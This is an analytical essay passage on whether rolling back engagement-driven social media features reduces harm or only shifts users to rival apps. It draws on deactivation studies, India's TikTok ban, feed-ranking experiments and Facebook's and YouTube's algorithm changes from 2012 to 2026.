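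A year after India banned TikTok, RedSeer found that Indian apps' daily users were at about 97% of the pre-ban level. But Inc42's *Moj, Josh & Other Indian Short Video Apps Forging Loyal User Bases* (2021) reported that the apps had kept only 67% of TikTok's users, and the rest were new. Time spent was 30 minutes, or 55% of the June 2020 level. If that is an average per user, and former TikTok users were typical, Indian apps had replaced about 37% of those users' earlier viewing time. By October 2021, the Indian apps had 230–250 million monthly users, compared with TikTok's 170 million at the time of the ban, according to Business Today (2021). Going by user counts, rivals seemed to have more than replaced TikTok, but much of the original viewing may not have come back.

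### People who leave for weeks

In deactivation studies, researchers pay a random group of people to close their accounts for a while. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) summarises the best-known early example, a 2020 study of Facebook by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues. The study compared 580 people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks with 1,081 who did not. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and watching television, and they reported greater wellbeing. They also spent less time on other social media, which, taken literally, would make the replacement rate for social media negative.

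These results relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time. Guy Aridor's *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* instead used phone data from an experiment that shut off Instagram or YouTube on participants' Android phones. The estimates were imprecise because the experiment had only 366 students and the restriction lasted only a week, but they suggested considerable movement to both Facebook and activities off the phone.

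A much larger study found that less of the freed time went to offline activities. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest to stay off for only the first week. More than a quarter of the participants provided usable records of their phone use.

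Leaving Facebook reduced time on its app by 37 minutes a day but total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes, so about three quarters of the time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and had no clear effect on total app time, which suggests that all of it went to other apps. Both results fit within the payment experiment's wide margins of error. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook or Instagram goes to other phone apps, though much of it goes to apps that are not social networks.

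People's moods still improved slightly. Allcott and colleagues combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into one index, which rose by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram. Either change would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after correction for the study's many outcomes. Leaving Instagram had a larger estimated effect, 0.111 standard deviations, among women aged 18 to 24.

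If these effects are real, they count against the replacement argument's third premise, that a rival's product does as much harm. The Instagram users spent just as long on their phones and felt slightly better, so the apps they moved to were presumably less harmful to their mood than Instagram. Stopping a service can still reduce harm at a replacement rate close to 1 if the replacement is less harmful.

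Leaving can also weaken demand. In the 2020 study, people used Facebook much less even after they were free to return. The Hamilton Project, an economic-policy group, describes another experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The results suggested that digital addiction, meaning habit together with poor self-control, accounts for around a third of social media use. Paying people to cut down for three weeks reduced their use even after the payments stopped. Some demand therefore seems to come from recent use, though the replacement argument tends to treat demand as independent of what firms do.

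There is much less evidence about AI chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people give up AI for two weeks and found that they felt less lonely and interacted more with others, with no significant change in their working time. Because they gave up all AI, the experiment does not show how many users would switch to another company's chatbot if one company withdrew its own. Switching chatbots may be easier than switching social networks, since users don't need their friends to switch too.

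### When everyone loses the service together

Most people in these studies left a network while their friends stayed on it. Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment on the proposed American TikTok ban compared leaving alone with losing the app together, and the difference was most striking for Snapchat. When TikTok users imagined giving up TikTok alone, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. When they imagined a ban on everyone, the share who valued Snapchat more was 15 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. People mainly use Snapchat to send messages, so it becomes a better substitute when their friends need one too.

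Bursztyn and colleagues also studied a challenge at the University of Chicago in which over 800 undergraduates limited their use of Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes the students cut from these two apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, compared with 0.9 to 4.1 minutes in earlier studies of people who left a platform individually.

The gap is large, but the challenge had no control group, so anything else that changed in those two weeks could have affected the result. The students were also only about 11% of the university's undergraduates, and many of their friends presumably carried on as usual. Bursztyn founded and runs NOMO, a company that supplied data for the study. In Meta's 2021 outage, all of its users lost the service together, yet Bursztyn and colleagues report that Rehse and Valet (2025) found substitution similar in size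 to that in Aridor's individual experiment. The outage lasted six hours, which may have been too short for friends to regroup elsewhere.

### What the estimates imply for harm

Each estimate of $d$ can go into the formula for the net reduction in harm, $Q(h_A - d\,h_B)$. The fourth column of the table assumes that an hour on the replacement does as much harm as an hour on the original. The last column gives the point at which stopping would start to increase harm.

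| What people gave up | What counts as a replacement | $d$ | Harm removed | Harm rises if the replacement is worse by a factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, for pay (Goodman and colleagues) | TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat | 0.14 | 86% | 7.2 |
| Facebook, for pay (Goodman and colleagues) | All other phone apps | 0.61 | 39% | 1.6 |
| Instagram, for pay (Goodman and colleagues) | TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat | 0.32 | 68% | 3.2 |
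| Instagram, for pay (Goodman and colleagues) | All other phone apps | 0.71 | 29% | 1.4 |
| Facebook, for six weeks (Allcott and colleagues) | All other phone apps | 0.75 | 25% | 1.3 |
| Instagram, for six weeks (Allcott and colleagues) | All other phone apps | About 1 | About 0% | 1.0 |
| TikTok in India, by October 2020 | Other short-video apps | 0.43 | 57% | 2.3 |
| Part of TikTok and Instagram, as a group (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Other social apps | 0.86 | 14% | 1.2 |

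The estimate depends as much on which replacements are counted as on which study is used. Counting every phone app as equally harmful treats an hour of solitaire like an hour of Instagram, while counting only three rivals treats solitaire as harmless. A middle course is to weight each replacement by its harm. Suppose an hour on any large social app, including whichever of Facebook and Instagram the user keeps, does as much harm as an hour on the app given up, an hour on anything else on the phone does half as much, and time off the phone does none. In the payment experiment, giving up Facebook would then remove 60% of the harm, and giving up Instagram 42%.

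These figures suggest that stopping achieves something when one person leaves Facebook, and probably when one person leaves Instagram. The evidence is mixed for people who leave together, as they do when a service is withdrawn. The substitution rate was 0.86 in the Chicago challenge but about 0.43 for other short-video apps after India's TikTok ban, and substitution during Meta's 2021 outage was similar to what Aridor found when people left alone. For a stop to do harm, the replacement would have to be worse as well as popular. In the one study here that measured both phone use and mood, people felt slightly better on the replacements.

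Meta's involvement in this evidence calls for some caution. List and his coauthors on the payment study worked for Meta on the case, though they state that Meta did not fund the paper. Meta wanted to show that its apps had many competitors, so it stood to gain from findings that people moved to TikTok and YouTube rather than Snapchat. Evidence that people spent the time on games or sleep also helped Meta, because it suggested that Facebook competed with almost everything. Meta therefore benefited from a wide spread of destinations, which need not mean a high replacement rate for social media. Meta employees also helped write the 2025 deactivation study, but its academic authors were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text.

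All these studies differ more fundamentally from a rollback, in which people keep the service but find it duller. Even the payment experiment, which did not shut down any service, was a drastic change. Goodman and colleagues estimate that Facebook's ads put users off about as much as a charge of 68 cents a day would. At $4 an hour, a typical participant's 75 minutes a day on Facebook would cost $5, about seven times that charge.

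In their model, the lost time divides among the alternatives in the same proportions whether people leave because they are paid to or because they see more ads. This follows from the model's assumptions, which the researchers did not test, and it may not hold for a duller feed. People who earn money for each hour they stay away, and can check their progress on a daily dashboard, may decide to put the phone down. Someone who is bored with one feed still wants entertainment at that moment and can open another with a tap. However, the hours a duller feed loses first may be the ones people cared about least, and they might spend those asleep.

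## Experiments that change the feed of a running platform

Platforms can directly measure how much a rollback would reduce use of their service. They change the feed for a randomly chosen group, leave everyone else's alone, and compare how much the two groups use the service. With a new feature, they often do the reverse and keep a holdout, a random group of users who do not receive it. Similar trials can test whether turning an algorithm off reverses its effects on people.

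### The cost of a chronological feed

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how researchers from Meta and universities recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys. Some participants also let the researchers track what they did on other apps and websites. An outside academic appointed by the project to observe it judged the work rigorous, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

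*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews what companies have learned from testing their feeds. The review, written by platform employees and academics, reports that time on Facebook fell by an average of 20% and time on Instagram by 10%.

Some of that time went to rival platforms. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok, or 2.19 hours over the whole study, and 20% more on YouTube, or 5.63 hours. Together that is 7.8 hours, or about five minutes a day. The share of the lost time that this represents depends on whether these people were Facebook or Instagram users, which Iyer does not say. Someone who had been spending an hour a day on Facebook would have cut 12 minutes, so about 43% of the lost time would have gone to TikTok and YouTube. Someone who had been spending an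 hour a day on Instagram would have cut six minutes, so the share would be 87%.

The hour a day is an assumption, but even at two hours these rates would exceed the 14% and 32% that went to TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat in the payment experiment. So people may well switch to a rival more readily when they are bored than when they are paid.

A milder change reduced time on Facebook much less. In another trial from the same project, which studied heavy users, researchers removed all reshared posts from some participants' feeds. Participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares reduced time spent by about 5%. Iyer reports no significant move to other platforms, though a move that small would have been hard to detect.

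The chronological feed was less engaging but not better in every respect. Guess and colleagues found that it showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both apps. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by about 70%, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to their time on the app, they still saw about 36% more posts from untrustworthy sources. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feed had also been marking down low-quality posts, so people lost that filter along with the engagement ranking. A company could keep the filter while dropping the rest of the ranking. But a rollback does not automatically make the time people still spend on the platform less harmful, and its effect can differ from one harm to another.

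### Reels, friends' posts and toxic posts

The largest published effect of a single feature comes from Instagram's holdout test, which withheld Reels from some users. Users who had Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram and opened the app over 10% more often, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that "nothing I can think of ever moved time by 48 percent". Facebook ran an equivalent test and found similar results.

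Taken in reverse, these figures suggest that removing Reels from Instagram would cut the time users spend there by about a third but their visits by only about a tenth. Most of the loss would come from shorter sessions, as in the model of impulse and judgement, though session length doesn't measure whether people would miss that time. The figures also suggest that a company could remove its most absorbing feature and most of its users would still return each day.

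The company would also lose a smaller share of its revenue than of its users' time. The court found that Meta shows fewer ads on Reels than elsewhere, and that the shift towards Reels was costing it revenue in the short term. The estimate is uncertain, because people used to Reels might react more strongly to losing them than the holdout group did to never having them.

In Facebook's trial, raising or lowering the number of friends' posts by 20% barely changed time spent. The court found that friends' original posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in the Facebook feed, so a 20% change at that level would replace only about three posts in a hundred. The trial therefore cannot show what would happen if Facebook went back to a feed made up mostly of friends' posts.

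Meta might not be able to build a feed of friends' posts now, because people have moved from posting publicly to sending private messages. An internal Instagram presentation warned that the app was running out of friends' posts to show. Meta could quickly restore the old ranking, but it would have far fewer of these posts to rank.

Toxic posts seem to hold people's attention. *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) reports a large field experiment that used a browser extension to study how exposure to toxic content affects engagement and welfare. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues as causal evidence that toxic content draws more engagement. A platform that hides insults and threats should therefore expect people to use it somewhat less, at least at first.

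### Ranking for less hostility

Stray and colleagues tested whether a feed can be less divisive without losing its audience. They asked other researchers to submit ranking methods, chose three through peer review and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 posts to the study's server, which reordered them, removed some or added others before the person saw them.

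The final sample was 9,386 Americans. The researchers assigned 2,729 to the platforms' normal ranking and the rest to one of five alternatives, which ran for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two of these ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from credible outlets.

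Across all five rankings, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The exception was the ranking for posts that both parties would value, which had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit and reduced time on X. X's existing ranking apparently did not maximize the time people spent there, at least on desktop computers, so a company cannot assume that its own ranking does.

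The benefits were also small. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. American polarisation has been rising by about 0.6 points a year, so this would reverse two and a half years of that increase. In an earlier ten-day trial on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy lower in the feed, and the gap narrowed by 2.1 points.

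The new feeds slightly lowered people's ratings of their experience on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and moved down hostile ones reduced polarisation with no clear drop in ratings, which makes it the most promising of the five for a company acting alone.

The experiment changed each participant's feed on all three platforms at once, so it did not fully test what happens when one platform acts alone. Someone who found Facebook duller could not switch to an unaltered feed on X on the same computer. They could switch to a phone, where the extension did not work and where most people do most of their scrolling. The change of a few seconds on desktop may therefore be close to the whole effect, or the experiment may have missed a larger shift to unaltered feeds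 on phones. Stray and colleagues conclude that business incentives do not rule out healthier ranking, and their results support that for changes of this size.

### Losses that fade and losses that last

Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Several longer trials had different results at the end than at the start. The first four rows of this table come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the last from a post by Meta's data scientists in *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

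| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook orders posts more by date (2018) | Time down 3% after 10 days | Still falling when the trial ended |
| Twitter keeps some users on a chronological feed (from 2016) | Not reported | About 38% fewer posts seen a day, years later |
| Facebook drops some quality rules from its ranking | Posts seen up by about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
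| YouTube moves down tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than the holdout's after three months |
| Facebook sends far fewer notifications | Use down | Higher use after a year |

YouTube would have wrongly concluded from a two-week test that demoting trashy videos lost it viewers, and Facebook would have wrongly concluded that its rules against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts were holding it back. For changes like these, the replacement argument applies only to the first weeks or months. After that, the platform has lost no hours for a rival to pick up, and the company's own impatience or the way it measures success stops it from making the change.

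Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people given a chronological feed were still spending substantially less time on the platform, and were still more likely to leave, after months or years. Removing misleading headlines probably has a different long-term effect because people learn slowly whether a service is worth opening. A misleading headline wins a click today but makes the next visit less likely, so removing it increases use later. A purely chronological feed doesn't predict what each person will like, and users don't come back more over time to make up for that loss. A company that wants to soften its feed when its competitors don't would therefore do better to change what its ranking aims for than to abandon ranking.

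Instagram avoided even the early loss. Meta (2022) describes a model that chooses notifications by how much each would change what the person does. The usual method is to send the notifications people are most likely to tap, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. Using this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications without a decline in engagement.

These accounts come mostly from the companies, and a company has more reason to publish a short-term loss that led to a later gain than one that didn't. The Facebook post gives no figures for the initial fall or the eventual gain. Still, the results from Facebook's missing quality rules became public through leaked documents and a journalist's book, and they are consistent with the companies' accounts.

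A company can also offer a calmer design as an option and leave the default unchanged. It loses little by doing so, because hardly anyone chooses the option. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden.

### What remains after the algorithm is switched off

A company can reverse its software almost immediately, and the trials suggest that many partial rollbacks reduce use by a few per cent or less. Reversing the software's effects on users may be harder. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is, in an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation.

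X offered two tabs, one chronological and one algorithmic. Of the 4,965 American users who finished the study, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for seven weeks. This let the researchers see what happened when the algorithm was turned on for people used to the chronological feed, and when it was turned off for people used to the algorithm.

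| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People using X at least as much as before | Up 5.2 percentage points | Down 1.6 points, not significant |
| Overall engagement | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | Up 0.12 standard deviations | No clear change (up 0.02) |
| People following any conservative account | Up 3.7 points, from 8.0% to 11.7% | No clear change (up 0.2 points) |

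The shift in views would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. That is large for a feed experiment, since Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. People who switched to the algorithm, for example, were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change.

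Turning the algorithm off did not produce the opposite shift. A small sample does not explain this, because that part of the study had 3,759 participants and the other had 1,206.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists, and more conservative posts in particular, than the chronological feed did. Some users liked these posts and followed the accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these users kept seeing the activists' posts after the algorithm was turned off.

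In a hypothetical example, someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. The algorithm introduces this person to ten activists who each post ten times a day, and the person follows them all. If the person then returns to the chronological feed, half of its 200 daily posts will still come from accounts that the algorithm introduced.

The researchers could partly check this because some participants ran a browser extension that recorded both tabs. Among people new to the algorithm, the *chronological* tab contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it did for those who had never switched. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Among long-standing users of the algorithm, seven weeks without it brought back posts from news organisations but did not clearly change the kinds of accounts they followed or the amount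 of conservative content they saw.

Another explanation is that the two groups differed to begin with. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Adjusting for these differences changed the results little, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they could not measure traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. Seven weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of several years.

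Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same process explains the 2020 trial, in which three months of a chronological feed left political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram unchanged. That is possible, but nobody has tested the opposite switch there, from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one. Facebook's algorithm may have changed attitudes in a way that outlasted the switch to a chronological feed, or it may have had little effect on them to begin with. Neither the 2020 result nor the X result shows whether Facebook's algorithm was harmful.

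Whether a move to the right counts as harm depends on one's politics, but the same process would work equally well for accounts that promote extreme diets or gambling. A company that wanted to undo its algorithm's effects would probably have to do more than switch it off. It could, for example, show users the accounts they had followed on its recommendation and ask whether they still wanted them, though none of these trials tested that.

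### When everyone's feed changes at once

In all these experiments, a small group gets a new feed while the rest of the platform stays the same. A real rollback would change the rest of the platform too.

The people who make the posts would be the first to adapt to a changed feed. The political scientist Munger argues in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* that ranking affects them most, because they watch their audience figures and produce more of whatever does well. No newspaper or influencer will change style because a few thousand people in a trial have stopped seeing angry posts, but many would if the whole audience did. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues found that tweets chosen for engagement left people feeling worse about their political opponents than tweets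 in chronological order did. They also note that the 2020 trial could not capture any effect of ranking on what people write. If creators adapted to a calmer feed, it would become less harmful than the trials suggest, and perhaps more interesting.

In the 2020 trial, participants who were given a chronological feed still had friends using the algorithmic one. They saw posts that those friends had found through the algorithm and shared, so the trial did not fully remove the algorithm's influence.

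Use could fall by more than the trials suggest, because people use a network partly to interact with each other. Suppose a duller feed would cut one person's use by 10% if nobody else's feed changed, and that every 1% fall in everyone's use makes each person cut back by a further 0.3%. The total percentage fall, $x$, then satisfies $x = 10 + 0.3x$, which gives about 14%. These numbers are invented, and we cannot estimate real ones from the trials, because the participants' friends went on posting and commenting as usual.

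Rivals do not respond to a trial, but after a rollback they might make their own products more compulsive or advertise to users bored by the change. Friends could also move to another platform together.

Researchers cannot easily change the feed of a whole country, so Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated such a change in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. Their model first estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, based on how often those accounts post and what similar users have retweeted. It then estimates which of those posts the user will retweet, based on the user's past behaviour. They fitted the model month by month to the Italian debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022.

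Giving every simulated user a chronological feed modestly reduced retweeting. Users spread their attention over more accounts, and the separate audiences that had formed around groups of politicians and outlets overlapped more, in every month studied. A trial on individuals could miss this overlap entirely, because it is a feature of the network and not of any one person's opinions. Two measures aimed at users, teaching them to recognise manipulation and prompting them to think about accuracy, also reduced retweeting but left the audiences as separate as before.

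The simulation reproduces the level of retweeting fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real months. It reproduces the separation of audiences less well, with a correlation of 0.61, and overstates it. It also takes the politicians' and outlets' posts as given, so it leaves out the response that Munger considers most important, and it contains no rival platform.

Pisani and colleagues then searched for a ranking change that a company might adopt willingly. They found one that increased retweeting, widened users' attention and brought audiences together, but its effects on attention and audiences were only about a tenth as large as those of the chronological feed.

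## Platform design changes and their reversals, 2012 to 2026

Companies have often changed the feed for everyone at once, so creators, advertisers and rivals could react. Unlike the trials, these episodes have no control group, so it is often unclear how much of what followed was due to the change. It can also be unclear whether the company was giving anything up, because a firm that is already losing users has reasons other than restraint to change its product.

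### From clicks to hours

Until 2012, YouTube mostly recommended videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, since a click counted even if the viewer left after five seconds. In March 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. By the company's account, views immediately fell by about 20%, but it kept the change. Its managers then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, about ten times the existing level, and YouTube reached it in 2016.

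YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time cut clicks by a fifth, but it began a plan to increase the hours people spent watching. Rivals made similar changes, and in 2015 Facebook began taking account of how long people looked at each post. Creators made longer videos, while many animators, who may need weeks to produce a minute of film, complained that the new system worked against them. YouTube never went back to clicks, but it later added surveys asking viewers whether a video was worth their time. These surveys address the weakness of watch time in the model of impulse and judgement.

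### Fifty million hours a day

Facebook's changes of 2017 and 2018 are the best documented. In the last quarter of 2017, the company (now Meta) changed its video recommendations to show fewer viral videos. Facebook (2018) reported that its changes had cut time spent on the service by roughly 50 million hours a day, which it estimated was about 5% of the total. Facebook had 1.4 billion daily users in December 2017, so the average user spent about two minutes less per day, down from about 43.

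The fall of 50 million hours came in the quarter before Mark Zuckerberg announced the News Feed overhaul in January 2018. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, attributes the fall to that overhaul, but the overhaul was a separate change with different effects.

The lost hours did no visible damage to Facebook's business. Revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier, mainly because advertisers paid more for each advert. According to Marketing Dive, the average price of an advert had risen by 43%, while the number of adverts shown had risen by only 4%. These figures cannot show how much Facebook would have earned if it had kept those hours.

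Huddleston reports that Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million. The video cuts may not have caused the drop, because Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, had found that Americans' use of Facebook was already declining in August and September. He thought the company was partly responding to that decline.

### Points for comments

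Zuckerberg presented the January overhaul as a sacrifice too. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected time on Facebook and "some measures of engagement" to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, describes another motive that the company publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually abandon the service. In a training video, one employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

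The two motives are compatible, and the employee's remark connects them. But a company trying to revive commenting was trading one kind of engagement, passive viewing, for more of another that it considered more important for its survival.

Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its staff had a little over a month to decide how much each interaction should count. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, based on the same document leak, gives the weights for early 2018 and two of the multipliers the company could apply.

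| Interaction | Points | Between members of the same group (× 0.5) | Between strangers (× 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different points for event replies but agree on the rest. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. If friends' likes counted in full, a holiday photograph with 60 of them earned 60 points, while an argument in which ten strangers each wrote a sentence earned 90, regardless of tone.

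To set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also drew on experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. People cared more about who had responded than about how. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added could receive as much weight as a comment. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, objected that the company apparently had not asked people about the content of the posts or comments.

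By Facebook's own measures, the change succeeded. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the service each day. The documents differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes a 2019 research note according to which time spent looking at the News Feed rose in 2018, along with revenue. Both could be right if people spent longer on the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook. Engagement with news articles had recovered by early 2019, when it was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017, according to figures from the tracking company NewsWhip reported in Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019).

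Facebook softened the change where it did reduce use. In April 2018, staff found that fewer Indians were using Facebook on Android phones each day because of it, and suggested making up the loss with more recommended videos. By the end of September, less than a year after cutting passive viewing, the company had begun to restore it by using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries.

### Warnings and partial repairs

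In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list, about things that almost all white people were guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

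BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern. In November 2018, one reported that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the problem extended to 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties in several countries also blamed the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, and Spain was in a crisis over Catalan independence at the time. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.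 The parties' accounts are still useful evidence of how people who post for a living respond when everyone's feed changes.

Facebook fixed the formula one part at a time. One part raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a long chain of reshares. In spring 2020, the company removed this boost for civic and health posts after finding in tests that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, then proposed removing it more widely. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

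The "angry" reaction started at five points, like the other reactions. Facebook later cut it to 1.5, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would drop to zero around the start of October. They had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications team which figure would be easier to defend in public. In the same round of changes, the company planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. In August 2021, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predictions of whether someone would comment on or share political posts.

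Zuckerberg's stated objection to Stepanov's wider change was that it would reduce interactions on Facebook. The leaked documents contain no evidence that he rejected it because a particular rival would gain. Fear of rivals may explain his objection, but a company with no competitors would also have disliked losing those interactions.

Some publishers could not undo the damage. Topix, a local news forum site that relied mainly on Facebook for visitors, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and another company bought it the next year.

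### Short video spreads from TikTok

No major rival copied Facebook's cut in passive video, and TikTok made passive video its main product. TikTok had only begun to appear outside China when Facebook made the cut, so probably few of the 50 million hours went there directly. But TikTok merged with the popular app Musical.ly in August 2018 and grew quickly by showing full-screen clips that software chose, mostly from strangers.

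TikTok's rivals then followed its example. Instagram launched Reels in more than 50 countries in August 2020. YouTube began testing Shorts in India the next month, soon after the country banned TikTok, and Snapchat launched Spotlight in November. These launches show how fast rivals will follow a firm that finds a better way to hold attention, though they don't show whether rivals would follow a firm that restrains itself.

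Reels greatly increased time on Instagram but at first reduced Meta's revenue. In late 2022, the company put this loss at more than $500 million a quarter. A year later it said the effect was roughly neutral, and by October 2025 Reels was bringing in over $50 billion a year. Meta could therefore accept a large loss for more than a year when it expected growth to follow. Since the company can survive such a loss in the short term, an executive who says it cannot afford a calmer feed is usually making a forecast about long-term growth.

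In the summer of 2022, Instagram tested a full-screen feed that resembled TikTok and showed people more posts from accounts they did not follow. A petition to "make Instagram Instagram again" spread in July after Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared it. Within days, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the company would end the full-screen test and temporarily show fewer recommended posts. He said that people were frustrated with the design and that the usage data were not good either.

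Only some users had the new design before the retreat, so no advertiser or creator yet depended on it. The wider move from friends' posts to recommended video continued. That same week, Zuckerberg had told investors that the share of recommended posts, then about 15% on Facebook and slightly more on Instagram, would more than double by the end of 2023. By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on Meta's alleged monopoly in 2025, Americans were spending only 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts.

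Instagram, too, only partly reversed its 2016 switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In 2022 it brought back a chronological feed, but people had to select it each time, and the ranked feed remained the default.

### Borderline videos and political posts

In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, where subscribers and people who searched could still find them. By December, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

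The change affected under 1% of YouTube's videos, so the company had little viewing to lose. Zuckerberg had also announced a similar policy for Facebook two months earlier, explaining that wherever the company draws the line, people engage more with posts the closer they come to breaking the rules. When the two largest platforms adopt similar restraints so close together, neither has much reason to fear losing that audience to the other. But advertisers, journalists and politicians were pressing both companies at the time, so both may have been responding to that pressure rather than one following the other.

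Meta showed users fewer political posts for about four years. Facebook began testing the change in February 2021, a month after the attack on the US Capitol, and said that users did not want politics to take over their feeds. By Facebook's estimate, political posts then made up about 6% of what Americans saw in its feed. Facebook extended the policy worldwide in 2022. In 2024, Instagram and Threads, also owned by Meta, stopped recommending political posts from accounts that people did not follow, unless users opted in.

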